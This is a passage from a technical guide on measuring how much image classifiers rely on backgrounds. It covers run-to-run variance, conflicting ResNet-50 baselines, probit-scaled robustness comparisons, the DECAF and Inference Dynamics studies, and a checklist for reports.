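None of these calculations covers the variation between training runs. Two copies of the same network trained from different random starting points make somewhat different mistakes. For example, a method's BG-gap might have a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. Averaging three runs then leaves a standard error of 1/√3 = 0.58 points. Combining this with a standard error of 0.60 from the choice of images gives a total of √(0.58² + 0.60²) = 0.83 points. Testing more images reduces only the error from the choice of images.

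Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, so a 95% confidence interval for their mean extends 4.3 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96.

Pairing training runs also makes the difference between two methods easier to measure. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared two ways of correcting a trained classifier on Waterbirds, with three runs of each. Worst-group accuracy was 89.8%, 90.7% and 91.3% for one method and 92.4%, 93.2% and 93.7% for the other. Each method varied by more than a point across runs, but the difference within each pair of runs was between 2.4 and 2.6 points. Their bootstrap accounts for variation between both runs and images by drawing training runs first and then images within them, using the same draws for both methods.

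A downloaded network usually comes from a single training run. A tester can show without retraining it that this copy relies on backgrounds, but a claim about the training method needs several runs. Li's intervals, for instance, apply only to the 40 copies in the study.

### A baseline that differs between papers

Published figures for the BG-gap of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 differ. The table compares those in the June 2020 preprint by Xiao and colleagues with those in the CGN paper by Sauer and Geiger. It also includes the ResNet-50 trained on Mixed-Rand, which offers a clue to the discrepancy.

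| Network | Paper | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | Xiao and colleagues | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet | Sauer and Geiger | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| Trained on Mixed-Rand | Xiao and colleagues | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 |
| Trained on Mixed-Rand | Sauer and Geiger | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 |

Both gaps are calculated correctly from the accuracies reported with them, so the discrepancy isn't an arithmetic error. The two papers' accuracies differ by 3.9 points on Mixed-Same and 2.6 on Mixed-Rand, more than the gaps do. Random sampling of images doesn't explain this, since the same network should give the same answers on the same images.

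The two papers' results for the network trained on Mixed-Rand agree to within 0.2 points on every set. That network has only nine outputs, so it needs no conversion from 1,000 classes. The agreement suggests that the papers used different conversion rules or different trained copies of the ImageNet network, and it makes a change in the test images less likely. It is weak evidence if Sauer and Geiger copied those figures from Xiao and colleagues instead of measuring them.

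Changing the conversion rule from the top class of 1,000 to the top class of 370 can't explain the whole pattern. It would raise accuracy on the composites, but it couldn't lower accuracy on Original, which is 0.6 points lower in the CGN paper. Switching to summed probabilities could produce both differences, and so could using another copy of the network. The cause is unconfirmed, but testing one published copy of ResNet-50 with each rule, then repeating the test with the images cropped differently, could narrow it down.

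How large an improvement appears depends on the baseline. The CGN-trained classifier has a gap of 3.3 points, which is 4.0 points below Sauer and Geiger's own baseline but only 2.7 below that of Xiao and colleagues. Li and colleagues, who built ImageNet-W, measured a gap of 5.2 points for an ordinary ResNet-50, which would reduce the improvement to 1.9. A tester should therefore run the baseline with the same code and images as the new method, rather than take a figure from another paper.

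### Separating robustness from general accuracy

A classifier may do better on random backgrounds just because it classifies images better in general. In Li's experiment, classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to lose less on the hardest pairing, with a rank correlation of −0.80 on the new photographs.

Miller and colleagues (2021, summarised by Li) found that accuracy on a shifted test set is close to linear in accuracy on the ordinary test set when both are on a *probit* scale. The probit converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the step from 84% to 97.7% is as large as the step from 50% to 84%.

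A tester can fit a line to the probit-scaled accuracies of ordinary classifiers and check whether a new method lies above it. For example, if the probit of shifted accuracy is always 1 lower than the probit of ordinary accuracy, a classifier with 84% ordinary accuracy should score 50% on the shifted set, and one with 93% should score about 68%. A method that raises a classifier's ordinary accuracy from 84% to 93% and its shifted accuracy from 50% to 68% gains 18 points on the shifted set but stays on the line. A method that raises shifted accuracy to 55% while ordinary accuracy stays at 84% gains only 5 points, but all 5 are beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts.

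The same calculation for the three networks that Kuhn and colleagues compared uses a line through the results for InfoNCE and SigLIP on Original and Mixed-Rand. The line predicts that a network with LeVLJEPA's accuracy on Original should score 79.6% on Mixed-Rand, and LeVLJEPA scored 79.75%. Two points are a weak basis for a line, but LeVLJEPA shows no sign of being more robust to backgrounds than its higher ordinary accuracy would predict.

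#### When a straight line is a warning

Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that this linear relation may indicate a faulty test. They say it appears when the shifted test set keeps the association between the spurious cue and the label, and that reversing this association should break the linear relation.

Suppose two classifiers that distinguish cows from camels both score 90% on ordinary photographs, where 90% of the animals stand on their usual ground. One uses only the ground, and the other uses only the animal. In a new set of photographs where 80% of the animals stand on their usual ground, the ground classifier scores 80% and the animal classifier 90%. In a second new set, where only 10% do, they score 10% and 90%. Better use of the ground raises accuracy on the first new set and lowers it on the second, so accuracy on ordinary photographs is a reasonable guide to the first set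 but a poor guide to the second.

This warning matters most for sets of unedited photographs, where nobody controlled which backgrounds go with which objects. If accuracy on such a set closely follows ordinary accuracy, grass may still predict cows in that set. But the tester knows the pairing in composites. In Mixed-Rand, for example, the backgrounds carry no information about the class, however the scores are related. A straight-line relation between Mixed-Rand and ordinary accuracy could mean that the classifiers rely on backgrounds to a similar degree because they learned from similar photographs.

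Li tested whether a hard pairing of objects and backgrounds weakens the relation between ImageNet accuracy and composite accuracy. Across the 14 classifiers, the correlation between the probits of the two accuracies was 0.87 over all combinations of object and background and 0.93 on the hardest pairing, so the relation showed no sign of weakening. However, this doesn't directly test the argument by Salaudeen and colleagues, because the hardest pairing doesn't reverse the usual associations. For example, it puts airplanes on buildings, and the two often appear together in ordinary photographs.

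### Looking at individual images

The BG-gap is an average over thousands of objects, so gains offset some of the losses. In the invented example, 450 losses and 154 gains give a gap of 7.3 points, but a random background changed whether the answer was right for 604 objects, or 15%. Two studies from 2026 examine such pairs of images more closely.

#### DECAF: how the difference develops

In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) audited 72 classifiers on ImageNet-9. Twenty-four were existing ImageNet classifiers, and the other 48 came from fine-tuning six network designs on four versions of the training images: with original backgrounds, random backgrounds, next-class backgrounds, or the object alone.

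The method takes two images of the same object on different backgrounds. Both start from the same heavily blurred image and gradually become clear. At each stage, the method subtracts the classifier's score for one image from its score for the other, then compares that difference with the final one:

- If the final difference is large enough to matter, earlier differences in the same direction count as *evidence*, and those in the opposite direction count as *contradiction*.
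- If the final difference is negligible, all the earlier differences count as *fragility*.

In this made-up example, a final difference below 0.02 counts as negligible:

| Object | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Fully clear | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.1625 |
| B | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.1625 |

The average size of the difference is the same for objects A and B. For A, the difference is mostly evidence that the background affects the final answer. For B, it reflects only fragility, because the background matters only while the image is partly blurred.

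To check whether the categories are meaningful, the study compared them with the classifiers' behaviour. One check tested how well each measure identified pairs in which a classifier recognised the object on a fitting background, but a random background changed its answer or cut the probability of the right class by at least 0.20. The figures give the chance that a pair with this behaviour scores higher than a pair without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Evidence reached 0.930 and the average size 0.900, but the final difference alone was highest, at 0.960, unsurprisingly, since the behaviour is itself a difference between the final images. A tester who only wants to find objects whose recognition depends on the background can therefore compare the two clear images and skip the blurred stages.

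Fragility is meant to find pairs that look safe in the final comparison but aren't. The test covered pairs with a final difference below 0.02 and counted a pair as unsafe if a different kind of damage to the background changed the answer or shifted the probability of the right class by at least 0.20. Fragility scored 0.878, against 0.433 for the average size. This gap is puzzling because, when the final difference is negligible, the whole response counts as fragility, so the two scores should be identical if the same cut-off applies to both. The advantage must depend on a detail such as a different cut-off or a different set of pairs, and a tester should reproduce it before relying on it.

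The main result comes from 8,289 comparisons between cases with different behaviour but nearly the same average size. In 96.4% of them, the largest of the three categories matched a behaviour that was present. The average size did so in 35.0%, which is close to guessing among three options because the cases had been matched on average size. The advantage of the three categories was smaller outside the matched cases. Within narrow ranges of average size, the three categories scored 0.677 and the average size scored 0.517.

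The audit also shows that tests that hide parts of an image can give different results depending on how the image is revealed. When the images became clear patch by patch instead of all at once, the average size rose by a factor of about 1.8, although the classifiers and the final images were the same. Fragility more than quadrupled, while evidence barely changed. For pairs from Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, the two rankings of the classifiers by average size had a correlation of only 0.17, compared with 0.86 for the rankings by evidence. Accuracy on the fully clear images doesn't depend on how they are revealed.

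#### Inference Dynamics: where the background's influence goes

Wang and Lu trace the background's influence through the network. For ImageNet-9, they pair each Mixed-Same image with the Mixed-Rand image that has the same object in the same place. They run both through the network, then take one layer of the Mixed-Same run and replace the values at the background's positions with those from the Mixed-Rand run. If this changes the final score as much as changing the background in the image did, the network still carries the background's influence at those positions in that layer.

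For example, a class might score 8 on the fitting background and 5 on the random one. If replacing the background values in an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, the replacement reproduces 2.7 points of the 3-point drop, or 90%. If the same replacement in a later layer lowers the score only to 7.7, it reproduces 10% of the drop. By that layer, most of the background's influence has spread to other positions, including those of the object.

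Wang and Lu define *lock-in* as the share staying at or below 20% for three layers in a row. In their main results, on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, lock-in occurred in 86% to 93% of pairs, typically a little over halfway through the network. These figures don't show how common lock-in is on ImageNet-9. The percentages are also only of pairs in which removing the cue clearly lowered the score, not of all images.

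Some of the effect follows from the networks' design. A standard vision transformer classifies an image using a separate summary token, which Wang and Lu never replace, so changing the background's tokens after the last layer can't affect the result. This design doesn't explain why lock-in usually begins much earlier than the last layer.

The replacement background also affects the result for an individual image. When Wang and Lu chose backgrounds in two ways, the depth of lock-in differed by more than a tenth of the network's length for about 40% of 2,312 pairs, although the images ranked similarly (a correlation of 0.79). A tester should try several backgrounds before claiming that a particular photograph depends on its background.

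A network's activity at the object's position may contain information from the background, so a late-layer map centred on the object is weak evidence that the network ignores the background.

Wang and Lu also use their measurements to correct classifiers, by rebuilding the background values in a layer chosen for each image. On Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 91.0% for Group DRO. But their method needs a background mask for every test image and Group DRO doesn't, so the comparison favours their method. Readers can see this difference because Wang and Lu list what each method needs at training and test time.

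### What a report should state

- The version of the test set, the number of images, and how the tester resized or cropped them.
- The exact copy of each network, with its training data.
- The rule for converting classes to groups, or how the tester fitted a linear classifier.
- Accuracy on Original, Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, as well as the BG-gap, and the result of a compositing check if there was one.
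- The accuracy of a baseline run with the same code, and where possible trained for as long on as many images.
- How many objects each classifier alone got right, with an interval based on paired answers.
- The number of training runs and how much they varied.
- Whether the result is better than ordinary accuracy would predict.
- What each method knew about the cue, in training and at test time.
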